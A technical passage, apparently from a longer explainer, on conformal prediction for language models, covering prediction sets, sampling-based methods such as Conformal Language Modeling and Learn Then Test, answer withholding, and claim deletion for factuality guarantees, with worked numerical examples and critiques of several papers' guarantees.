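The new score gives a single answer on about 46% of questions, compared with about 22% for RAPS, with almost no increase in average set size. However, its remaining sets are larger. If no sets are empty, the singleton-optimised sets with more than one option must contain (2.63 − 0.46)/0.54 ≈ 4.0 options on average, so the method returns either one answer or all four. The corresponding average for RAPS is about 3.1.

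A system that answers clear questions and passes the rest to an expert loses little from this, since the expert would read all the options anyway. RAPS better suits a student who wants to rule out one or two options before thinking further. The average set size does not reflect this difference.

### Empty and full sets

A model can also be too accurate for the chosen α, in which case some prediction sets are empty. Suppose the model's top option is correct on 95% of questions and the user asks for 90% coverage. If the scores are distinct, the upper bound from the previous section keeps coverage close to 90%, so the sets miss the correct answer on about 10% of questions. The top option is wrong on only 5%, so on at least about 5% of questions the set leaves out a correct top option. Because both scores admit options in order of probability, a set without the top option is empty.

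In general, if A is the model's accuracy, the share of empty sets is on average at least

A − (1 − α) − 1/(n+1)

whenever this is positive. With A = 0.95, α = 0.1 and 999 calibration examples, it is 4.9%.

Under the probability score, the other sets usually shrink to one option. A model that is accurate and confident gives most correct answers a low score, so the threshold might fall to 0.35. An option then needs a probability of at least 0.65, so no set can contain more than one option. The same is true for any threshold below 0.5. Of the three example questions, the ones with top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 get one option each, and the one with 0.30 gets an empty set.

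A set is empty when every option has a p-value of α or less, so even the best option fits worse than correct answers usually do. One of the options may still be correct, in which case the empty set is a miss and counts toward the 10% of misses that the user allowed. Under the probability score, empty sets occur on questions where the model has no clear favourite, so a user can reasonably treat them as a signal to ask someone else.

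The cumulative score gives empty sets to the questions the model answers most confidently. With a threshold of 0.90, the question with a top probability of 0.95 gets an empty set because 0.95 is above the threshold, while the question with a top probability of 0.30 gets three options. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by adding options until their total probability reaches the threshold and keeping the option that crosses it. The three example questions then get one, three and four options.

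Ye and colleagues instead replaced every empty set with the model's top option. Adding an option can only raise coverage, so the guarantee of at least the target coverage still holds, but the upper bound on coverage no longer does. For Qwen-14B on commonsense inference, coverage under the cumulative score was 99.2% when the target was 90%. With 5,000 calibration questions, no tied scores and empty sets left as they were, coverage should have been within a percentage point or two of 90%. The replacement, possibly together with tied scores, must therefore account for nearly all of the excess.

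A full set rules nothing out, though it is certain to contain the correct answer if the list does. One full set may only reflect a hard question. Full sets on every question, as GPT-4o apparently had on AMBOSS, mean that the score fails badly on more than a fraction α of the calibration questions. The user then needs a better score or a higher α.

If a model is so accurate that its prediction sets add little to its answers, a lower α makes them more informative. On reading comprehension, Qwen-14B was right on 91.5% of questions. At α = 0.1, its sets under the probability score averaged 1.00 options with 91.6% coverage, so they were practically the same as its answers. At α = 0.05, some sets would need a second option, and the user could see from these which questions are doubtful. But a lower α requires more graded examples. If a model is right on 99.5% of questions, α has to be below 0.005,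 and at α = 0.004 the smallest usable calibration set has 249 examples.

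## Sets of sampled answers to open-ended questions

An open-ended question has no list of options to score. A response of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 10⁹⁴ texts, and many of them may answer the question well. Researchers therefore sample a limited number of responses from the model and build the prediction set from those.

### At least one acceptable response

With many possible right answers, the guarantee has to rest on an acceptability check, such as a comparison with a reference answer or an expert's verdict. It then becomes

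P(the set contains at least one acceptable response) ≥ 1 − α

To calibrate, the developer can sample ten responses to each calibration question, check which are acceptable, and record the lowest nonconformity score among those. The set contains an acceptable response exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, so the same argument from ranks applies.

A set satisfies the new guarantee if it contains an acceptable answer, even if the user can't tell which one it is. For the Suez Canal question, a set with "1867", "1859" and "1869" is enough. Having to pick the right answer is a minor nuisance with three dates, but with five versions of a medical report, someone has to read all five and know enough to choose.

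If none of the ten responses to a question is acceptable, no threshold can put an acceptable one in the set, so the question's score is infinite. If more than about a fraction α of the calibration questions have infinite scores, the threshold is infinite too. The set then contains all ten responses, which may all be wrong, whereas an infinite threshold in a multiple-choice test returns every option, including the correct one.

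### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling. Their method has three thresholds and builds the set one response at a time:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality is below the quality threshold. Quality here is the model's probability for the response, adjusted for length.
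3. Discard it if it is too similar to a response already in the set. The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
4. Otherwise add it to the set and compute the confidence of the whole set. Stop if this reaches the confidence threshold.
5. If it does not, go back to step 1, up to a limit of 20 samples.

Suppose the quality threshold is 0.05, the similarity threshold 0.9 and the confidence threshold 0.8, and the confidence of a set is the sum of its responses' qualities. The Suez Canal question might go like this:

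| Sample | Response | Quality | What happens | Set confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1867 | 0.30 | added | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1867 | 0.30 | discarded as a duplicate | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1769 | 0.02 | discarded for low quality | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1869 | 0.55 | added, sampling stops | 0.85 |

The user gets two answers after four samples. Quach and colleagues also tried using the highest quality in the set as the set's confidence. As a baseline, they counted the samples.

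The developer has to calibrate all three thresholds together because they depend on one another. A strict quality threshold keeps the set small but may discard the only acceptable response, and the confidence threshold then has to be higher so that more responses are sampled.

### Choosing three thresholds with Learn Then Test

The quantile rule of split conformal prediction sets only one threshold. If a developer tries a thousand combinations of three thresholds on the calibration prompts and keeps the best, that combination may have scored best by chance. Quach and colleagues avoid this with Learn Then Test, a framework published by Angelopoulos and others in 2021, which treats each combination as a hypothesis to test.

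The hypothesis is that the combination is unsafe, meaning that its sets miss more than a fraction α of the time. A miss is a prompt whose set contains no acceptable response. The developer runs the combination on n calibration prompts, counts the misses, and computes a p-value from the binomial distribution:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of misses)

A combination's p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses if its true miss rate were exactly α. If the true rate is higher, so few misses are even less likely. The combination passes if its p-value is at most δ, the accepted risk of passing it wrongly.

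With 200 prompts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination passes if it misses on at most 12 prompts, or 6%. A combination with a true miss rate of 10% would average 20 misses. It would have 12 or fewer with a probability of 3.2%, which is below δ, and 13 or fewer with a probability of 5.7%, which is above it. The marginal rule would allow 19 misses, because it only requires (misses + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most α, and 20/201 is just below 0.1.

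The difference of seven misses comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability over calibration sets, not just on average. With 3,000 prompts, the difference is a smaller share of the total, and Learn Then Test allows misses on about 9% of prompts.

These numbers hold for a single combination. If a thousand were tested, some unsafe ones would probably pass by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests, which would allow only 5 misses in 200. Quach and colleagues use a less strict method. They use some of the calibration data to find promising combinations and order them from most to least likely to pass. They then test them in that order on the remaining data, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe combination can get through only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ however long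 the list is.

Every combination that passed is safe to use, so the developer can choose freely among them, even using the same data. Quach and colleagues choose the one that best balances small sets and few wasted samples. If no combination passes, the method returns nothing.

Like other high-probability guarantees, this one needs independent prompts, which rules out successive turns of the same conversation, as Quach and colleagues point out.

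### Results on early models

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with models that are very small by current standards:

| Task | Model | A response is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | an image encoder with GPT-2 small | an automatic labeller, CheXbert, gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | its ROUGE-L score against human summaries is at least 0.35 |
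| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |

They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits. The average miss rate never exceeded the target and was often close to it. On trivia questions, the two confidence measures based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as counting samples did, averaged over the error levels tested. On the longer texts, counting samples gave sets of comparable size. Using the highest quality in the set helped there by reducing the number of samples the model took after producing an acceptable one.

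These averages include only error levels the model could reach within 20 samples. In one of the news examples, the first acceptable summary was the 19th sample, so a limit of 18 would have left that prompt without an acceptable summary.

### The limit of sampling

If each sample independently has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, the probability that n samples include at least one acceptable response is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 88.2% for six samples and 91.8% for seven, so seven are enough for 90% coverage.

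The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance. A model that is right 30% of the time might instead always answer some prompts correctly and never the others. The table gives the highest coverage that a set built from the samples could reach in three cases:

| Prompts | 1 sample | 7 samples | 20 samples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have a chance of 0.3 | 30% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
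| 15% have no chance, the rest 0.3 | 25.5% | 78.0% | 84.9% | 85% |
| 70% have no chance, the rest are always right | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the second case, no number of samples, score or threshold gives 90% coverage. About 30 of 200 calibration prompts would be misses even if every set contained all the samples. Learn Then Test allows at most 12 misses, so it would almost certainly return no thresholds rather than a false guarantee, and the developer would have no system to use.

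This limit often keeps coverage below the target for real models. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tested three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six sets of short-answer questions, sampling 50 answers per question. A question is matchable if its reference answer matches at least one group of sampled answers. The share of matchable questions ranged from 21% to 100% across the 18 combinations of model and question set. With a target of 90%, coverage equalled this share to three decimals in 16 combinations and reached the target in only two. Coverage for Qwen3-8B was 81.1% on TriviaQA and 36.7% on SimpleQA.

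A larger model raised the matchable share somewhat, from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B in a separate comparison across all the questions, but it still matched only 36.6% of the SimpleQA questions. The strongest current models would presumably do better, though Azizi did not test any. For them, the limit would matter mostly at lower values of α, because a model that can never answer 2% of prompts cannot support an error level of 1%.

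### What later methods guarantee, and for which prompts

One way to handle prompts that have no acceptable sample is to assume that they do not occur. *ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for models that return only text. The method samples ten candidate answers per question and scores each by how often its meaning recurs and how similar it is to the other answers. The proof assumes that at least one candidate is correct for every new question, and the method requires the same of every calibration question.

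The paper defends this assumption using exchangeability. Since all n calibration questions have a correct candidate, a new question should lack one with probability at most 1/(n+1). But this holds only if new questions have been filtered in the same way, which a user cannot do without knowing the answers. If the model has no correct candidate for 15% of questions, such questions will still appear among the new ones even after they are removed from the calibration set. Sets with 90% coverage on the other 85% would then have 76.5% coverage overall.

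In the experiments, coverage was at least 90% for all seven models on all four datasets at α = 0.1. The average set size ranged from 1.03 for Llama 3 70B on trivia questions to 4.28 for Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions. At α = 0.01, coverage was at least 99% for every model and dataset. It was 100% for Llama 2 7B on the medical questions, although that model's single best answer was right only 38% of the time. It seems unlikely that ten samples would include a correct answer to every medical question unless the researchers also filtered the test questions or the correctness check was lenient. The results therefore support the guarantee for questions with a correct candidate but provide little evidence about the others.

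*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model has not produced it, for both calibration and test questions. The model then computes a probability for each candidate, and the quantile rule works as it does for multiple choice. Coverage is close to the target at any α because the correct answer is always among the candidates.

A user with a new question has no reference answer to add, so the set they get may not contain the correct answer. COPU guarantees only that the correct answer would pass the threshold if someone proposed it. This guarantee is still useful for comparing how uncertain different models are on a benchmark with known answers. A user could also test an answer from another source, such as a student's, by adding it to the samples and checking whether it passes.

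The paper compares COPU with Conformal Language Modeling on TriviaQA, using Llama 2 7B and eight coverage targets from 68% to 75%. It ranks methods by how close their coverage is to the target, and COPU ranks higher. But a coverage guarantee is a lower bound. Conformal Language Modeling was 1.4 to 1.5 points above every target, as expected from a method that guards against unlucky calibration sets, while COPU was slightly below five of them. COPU also had the reference answers in its candidate lists, so the comparison does not show which method would be more useful to a user.

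Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the failed prompts in the calibration set and use them to work out which error levels are possible. They define the minimum achievable risk level as

minimum α = (calibration prompts with no acceptable sample) / (n + 1)

With 30 failures among 200 prompts, the minimum α is 30/201, or 14.9%. For any α above the minimum, Li and colleagues choose the smallest sets for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. This is the quantile rule with an infinite score for every failed prompt. The guarantee is marginal and covers all prompts, including those the model cannot answer. They report that coverage met every feasible target in tests of five models on six datasets.

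The rule adds 1 to the number of misses, but the stated minimum does not, so 30 failures actually require an α of at least 31/201, or 15.4%. The minimum is also only an estimate from one calibration set. If the model's true failure rate is 15%, about 1.5% of calibration sets with 200 prompts will contain 19 failures or fewer. In those cases an α of 0.1 looks feasible, even though no set built from the samples can have more than 85% coverage.

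Azizi offers two guarantees. One comes from calibrating only on matchable questions, and it covers only matchable questions, as with ConU, but the paper states this restriction openly. The other is for a group that a user can identify in advance. A classifier predicts from the question alone, before any sampling, whether the question is matchable, and the developer calibrates on the questions that it predicts to be matchable. If ρ is the share of these that turn out not to be, then

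1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage in the predicted group ≤ 1 − ρ

With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, coverage in the group is between 70% and 80%. The classifier was only moderately good, with an AUROC of 0.67. Average coverage was 74% in the predicted group and 65% over all questions, so selecting questions this way raised coverage but left it well below the 90% target.

Azizi also tried adding an "abstain" label to the set after sampling. The label is correct if none of the samples matches the reference. Coverage was 92% when correct abstentions were counted. However, the system added the label on 46% of questions, and it was correct on only 57% of those.

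The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Prompts with no acceptable sample | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Language Modeling | count as misses | all prompts, with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets, if any thresholds pass |
| ConU | assumed not to occur | prompts with an acceptable sample |
| COPU | get the reference answer added | all prompts, but only for sets built with the reference answer at hand |
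| Li and colleagues | count as misses and limit α | all prompts, on average over calibration sets, if α is feasible |
| Azizi, first guarantee | left out of calibration | matchable questions |
| Azizi, second guarantee | predicted from the question | questions predicted to be matchable, with a loss of up to ρ |

Only Conformal Language Modeling and the method of Li and colleagues bound the error rate that matters to someone who has to answer whatever users ask. Both methods may indicate that the desired error level can't be achieved.

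### Errors in the acceptability check

All these guarantees concern responses that pass the check, which may differ from responses that are acceptable. Word overlap is an especially crude check. If the reference is "The canal opened in 1869", the response "The canal opened in 1867" shares four of its five words in order and gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8. "Ships first passed through in November 1869" shares only "in 1869" and scores 0.33. The threshold of 0.35 from the news task would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Summaries are longer than these sentences, so a single word counts for less, and a summary with one wrong name or number can still score well.

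Checks based on meaning can also accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. ConU accepts an answer if a small language model rates its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or more, so it may well accept an answer with one wrong digit. An entailment model, like the one that groups answers for semantic entropy, can be too strict if the answer and the reference must imply each other. "The canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction" implies that the canal opened in 1869, but the year alone doesn't imply the month or the length of construction. A model grader can allow for such differences, though it may also accept a fluent error that it would have made itself.

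Specialised checks also miss some errors. In one X-ray example from Quach and colleagues, the method stopped at its third report, which the check had accepted. That report described scarring in the right lung, but the researchers say it should have been the left. CheXbert's 14 labels do not distinguish left from right, so a set counts as a success even if its only "acceptable" report names the wrong lung.

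Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for truly acceptable responses if the check used in calibration never accepts an unacceptable response, even if it wrongly rejects some acceptable ones. Every real miss is then recorded as a miss, so the recorded miss rate is at least as high as the real one. Exact matching of trivia answers comes close to meeting this condition. A strict check leads to larger sets, though, and may make some error levels appear unreachable when they are not.

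Wrong acceptances make the guarantee false, and each additional sample adds another chance of one. Even an error rate that seems negligible for single responses can therefore hide much of the limit that sampling places on coverage. Suppose again that a model never gives an acceptable response on 15% of prompts, and that the check wrongly accepts 2% of unacceptable responses, independently of one another. Over 20 samples, it has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of accepting at least one. A third of these prompts then appear to have an acceptable response, and the apparent limit on coverage rises from 85% to 90%. The effect is smaller if the model repeats the same wrong answer, since the check will usually treat the copies alike.

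For a valid guarantee, a developer should recheck the responses that the check accepts. Azizi had a language model recheck answers that his automatic rule had failed to match, but he acknowledges that the audit did not validate all the positive matches. Rechecking only the rejections can raise the measured share of matchable questions but cannot lower it. If an expert reads every response that the check accepts on the calibration prompts and overrules the mistakes, the combined check never accepts anything the expert would reject. This makes it strict in the sense that the theorem requires, so the guarantee holds by the expert's standard.

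## Guarantees on a single response: withholding it or removing claims

Most users want one answer rather than a set to choose from. A developer can show a single response and still bound an error rate by withholding responses with low scores. For a long response, the developer can instead delete the doubtful claims and show the rest.

The coverage guarantee for sets does not carry over to the answers a system chooses to show, as the single-option sets of InternLM-7B illustrated.

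### Two error rates for a system that withholds answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and the developer releases only the answers that score at or above a threshold:

| Threshold | Released | Wrong among them | Error rate among released answers | Wrong answers as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 90 | 15% | 9% |
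| 0.8 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 1% |

The two error rates are linked by the acceptance rate, the share of prompts on which the system answers:

error rate among released answers = (wrong answers as a share of all prompts) / (acceptance rate)

A limit of 10% on wrong answers over all prompts allows the threshold of 0.7, although 15% of the released answers are then wrong. A limit of 10% on errors among released answers requires 0.8. The gap between the two error rates grows as the system answers less often. A system that answers one prompt in ten and is always wrong still meets the first limit, because it gives wrong answers to only 10% of all prompts.

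Someone reading a released answer needs to know the error rate among released answers. The share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer is more relevant to an operator who wants to limit how many wrong answers the system sends out.

### Bounding wrong answers over all prompts

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) bounds the share of all prompts that get a wrong answer. The method samples several responses to a prompt and has the model judge which of them match. Each response's score is the number of other samples that match it. The system returns the highest-scoring response if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know".

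To calibrate, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released on the calibration prompts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the marginal rule from the previous section, with released wrong answers in place of misses. It is a case of conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, as long as a stricter threshold can never increase the error. That condition holds here because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of released wrong answers or leave it unchanged.

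A system can satisfy the bound without being helpful. For example, one that never answers satisfies it for any α. If the model is wrong on less than a fraction α of prompts, answering every prompt also satisfies the bound, so no responses need to be withheld.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with a Gemini Pro model. The error rate stayed within its bound on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a dataset with longer responses. The method abstained much less often on Temporal Sequences than baselines that used token probabilities, and performed about as well as those baselines on TriviaQA.

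They acknowledge that agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. If such mistakes affect more than a fraction α of prompts, the responses containing them all get the highest possible score, and the method can meet the bound only by withholding every response.

### Bounding errors among released answers

The same rule does not work for the error rate among released answers, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. In the table, 50 of the 500 answers scoring 0.8 or more are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the 50 lowest-scoring of these answers are all correct, withholding them leaves 50 wrong answers out of 450, and the error rate rises to about 11%.

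*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) solves this by deciding on a batch of m new prompts together. In the paper, a response is "aligned" if it passes the user's chosen check.

1. Use some of the graded examples to train a small model that predicts whether a response is acceptable. The other n examples form the calibration set.
2. Compute the predicted score of every calibration response and every new response.
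3. Give each new response the p-value (1 + number of unacceptable calibration responses that score at least as high) / (n + 1).
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and release the k responses with the smallest p-values. Statisticians call this the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The p-value estimates how often a prompt gets an unacceptable response with a score at least this high. Multiplying it by the number of new prompts, m, therefore estimates how many unacceptable responses in the batch score at or above that level. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and 200 new prompts, and three unacceptable calibration responses score at least as high as the 80th-best new response. Its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so about 200 × 0.04 = 8 of the top 80 responses should be unacceptable. Because that is 10%, the system can release all 80 at α = 0.1.

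The theorem bounds the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unacceptable responses among those released. This share counts as zero if the system releases nothing from a batch. The convention hardly matters if the system releases many responses from every batch, but it changes what the guarantee means for small batches. With a single new prompt, the share is 1 if the system releases an unacceptable response and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate is the probability, over all prompts, of releasing an unacceptable response. Conformal alignment therefore guarantees no more than conformal abstention when it is applied to one prompt at a time.

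A small calibration set can also prevent the procedure from releasing any responses. With n calibration examples, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). For example, with 99 calibration examples, 500 new prompts and α = 0.1, the procedure releases either at least 50 responses or none.

The number of responses the method releases depends on the model's accuracy and on how well the predictor separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Gui and colleagues report that a lightweight predictor, such as one based on decision trees, works well for question answering and X-ray reports. Their question-answering tests used OPT-13B and Llama 2 13B, with 500 new questions at a time. They counted an answer as acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3. An answer with the wrong year can still pass this word-overlap check, so factual errors could be much more common than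 the bound on failing answers.

### A fixed threshold with a high-probability guarantee

A chatbot usually has to answer each prompt as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) sets one threshold in advance and bounds the long-run error rate among released answers. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

For each possible threshold, the developer counts the calibration answers it would release and how many of them are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard result for binomial data, converts the two counts into an upper limit on the true error rate. A threshold passes if this limit is at most α. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means:

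| Calibration answers released | Wrong answers allowed |
|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | cannot pass, even with none wrong |
| 29 | 0 |
| 46 | 1 |
| 61 | 2 |
| 200 | 12 |

The search starts with a strict threshold and loosens it until a threshold fails its test, like the ordered tests in Learn Then Test. The paper's formula also requires every stricter threshold to pass. Taken literally, this would rule out all thresholds, because the strictest ones release too few answers to pass. The search therefore has to start at a threshold that is fixed in advance and releases enough answers.

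Wang and colleagues tested five language models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. They report that COIN released more of the acceptable answers than conformal alignment while keeping the error rate within the bound. They attribute the difference to conformal alignment's Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they say rejects many acceptable answers. But a method with a high-probability guarantee should normally release fewer answers than one whose guarantee holds on average, so part of COIN's advantage may come from the choice of score or from not using graded examples to train a predictor.

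Even this stronger guarantee is an average over released answers. In the table of 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.8 gives an error rate of 10%. The rate is 5% among the 200 answers scoring 0.9 or more and 13% among the 300 scoring between 0.8 and 0.9. A user who sees only that the system released an answer cannot tell which group it is from.

### Deleting claims from a response

Withholding is wasteful for long responses. If a biography makes 20 claims and each has a 98% probability of being true, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is about a third. Withholding the biography because of one false claim would also discard the 19 true ones.

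Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the least certain claims from a response instead of withholding it. Their method, conformal factuality, returns a single text whose claims are all true with probability at least 1 − α.

The connection to prediction sets is that a text can stand for a set. The set consists of all the statements that entail the text, meaning that if the statement is true, the text must be true as well. For texts about when the Suez Canal opened, we can count the exact dates that would make each one true:

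| Text | Dates that entail it |
|---|---|
| The canal opened on 17 November 1869 | 1 |
| The canal opened in November 1869 | 30 |
| The canal opened in 1869 | 365 |
| The canal opened in the 1860s | 3,653 |
| (no claim) | every date |

A text is correct exactly when the set of dates consistent with it contains the true date. If the set is guaranteed to contain the true date 90% of the time, the text is therefore guaranteed to be correct equally often. Ordinary conformal prediction reaches its target by adding candidates to the set. Here, making the text less specific enlarges the set without anyone having to list its members. Deleting a claim also enlarges the set, because the remaining text rules out fewer possibilities.

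The procedure for a developer is:

1. For each calibration prompt, generate a response and have a language model split it into claims.
2. Score every claim, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true. One score is the number of times the claim recurs in five further responses to the same prompt.
3. Grade every claim, and record the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each response, or 0 if there is none.
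4. Take the k-th smallest of these n numbers as the threshold, with the same k as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new response, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold. A language model then merges the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine calibration responses score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.7. A new response with four claims, scoring 0.95, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.3, keeps the first two.

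The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks as before. With probability at least 8/10, the highest-scoring false claim in the new response scores at or below the threshold. In that case, the deletion removes every false claim, since the others score no higher.

A stricter error level leaves less text:

| α | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
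| 0.05 | infinite | 0 |

At α = 0.2, the method removes the third claim even if it is true. It protects against false claims but doesn't guarantee that true ones are kept.

### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method in 2024 with GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets and graded the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier grading by crowd workers. FActScore contains requests for biographies, NaturalQuestions contains real Google searches, and MATH contains competition problems. For MATH, they treated the solution steps as claims. The table gives the share of responses with no false claims.

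| Dataset | Before deletion | After deletion | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% | 93% | about three quarters |
| MATH | 75% | 95% | about 90%, for a gain of about 15 points |

The FActScore gain is large, but the baseline is very low, at about 25% according to another part of the paper. In one example, GPT-4 described the Bessarabian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore's party membership, political campaigns and work as a historian. The filtered version kept only his years of birth and death, his origins and the statement that he was a political activist.

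The samples are also small. When the researchers repeatedly calibrated on a random half of the prompts and tested on the other half, correctness averaged close to the target but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. These tests support the theorem, but the figures for any one dataset are imprecise. The researchers also counted subjective claims as correct, so the guarantee does not cover questionable opinions in a biography.

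### What counts as a failure

A response fails if it contains even one false claim, however many claims it makes. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* that this is rigid, since some users would tolerate a few errors in exchange for more detail. Mohri and Hashimoto offer a version that requires only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true, but they found that it brought little benefit.

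The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, which is a more serious gap. A filtered medical summary could drop a patient's penicillin allergy, keep ten true but trivial details, and still count as correct. Kuwahara and colleagues address this for summaries made of sentences copied from a document. Their method instead guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the summary keeps at least a chosen fraction of the important sentences.

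If the summary has to keep every important sentence, the developer records the lowest importance score among those sentences in each calibration document. With 100 documents and α = 0.1, the threshold is the tenth smallest of these scores, and the summary keeps every sentence that scores at least this high. A poor scoring method leads to long summaries, whereas in conformal factuality it leads to short responses.

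### Empty responses

A response that makes no claims contains no false ones, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. The proof depends on this convention because, when a model lacks accurate information about a topic, its response may contain no true claims to keep. But the convention also allows a system to reach any target rate of correctness by deleting every claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto reply that, in practice, their filter spread most of its deletions across the responses instead of emptying the hard ones. At α = 0.2 on FActScore, most biographies lost about half of their claims.

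This may not be true of other models and datasets, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* Their non-empty rate is the share of responses that keep at least one claim, and their non-vacuous factuality is the share of these that contain no false claims. Suppose 90 of 100 filtered responses count as correct, including 60 that are empty. The ten incorrect responses are all among the other 40, so non-vacuous factuality is only 75%.

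Conformal factuality has the same problem as withholding answers. It bounds the share of all prompts that get a text with a false claim, but a reader who receives a non-empty text needs the error rate among non-empty texts.

Chen and colleagues also measure sufficient correctness, the share of responses that contain enough correct information to answer the question. A low value can occur because the model's response lacked that information or because the filter removed it. They therefore also measure how many of the responses that were sufficient before filtering are still sufficient afterwards.

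### Missing steps in an argument

Claims in a biography can usually stand alone, but a step in a proof depends on earlier steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model works out the slope of a line in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and solves for an unknown. Claim filtering removes the errors later in the solution, but it also removes the second expression for the slope. The next step still says to set "these" equal, and the reader cannot tell what "these" refers to. The solution still counts as correct under claim filtering because every remaining claim is true.

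Coherent factuality is a stricter standard that requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph showing which claims depend on which others, and the filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. Calibration works as before, except that the threshold selects among groups of claims that meet this condition instead of being applied to each claim separately.

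On problems from MATH and from FELM, another factuality benchmark, the method met the target for coherent factuality, while calibration that ignored the graph often missed it. At 90% coherent factuality, the method kept at least 80% of the claims, so the stricter standard did not require much more deletion, at least on these problems.

The proof assumes that the graph is valid. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot strictly enforce this when a language model generates the graph, but they report that the graphs were good enough in practice. A solution can meet the coherence standard and still be useless, for example if it stops after the third of seven correct steps and never gives an answer.

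### Rewriting and posterior sampling

After deletion, a language model usually turns the remaining claims into fluent text. The guarantee covers the claims, and it extends to the new text only if the rewriting neither adds nor removes any. Mohri and Hashimoto state this assumption and suggest showing users the list of claims next to the text. Kuwahara and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds once a language model has rewritten the summary.

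*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples several complete responses and chooses at random among those with a high enough score, without editing them. The method scores each claim assuming the earlier claims are true, then multiplies these scores to get the score of the whole response, so one doubtful claim can disqualify a response. For example, three claims scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give a response score of 0.68.

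Sometimes no sample passes the threshold, so the method adds an abstention that always passes. In the experiments the abstention had a weight of 0.1, and 20 samples shared the remaining 0.9, or 0.045 each. Suppose five samples pass and one of them contains a false claim. The total weight of everything that passes is 0.1 + 5 × 0.045 = 0.325. The user then gets:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
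| an abstention | 0.100 / 0.325 = 31% |
| a fully correct response | 0.180 / 0.325 = 55% |
| a response with a false claim | 0.045 / 0.325 = 14% |

The developer computes the probability of a false claim for every calibration prompt at every threshold. A stricter threshold can raise this probability if it removes a correct response and leaves a false one. The method therefore replaces each value with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, so that conformal risk control applies. The method again bounds the share of all prompts that get a response with a false claim, counting abstentions as correct. This bound holds without approximation when the system chooses among a fixed number of samples in this way.

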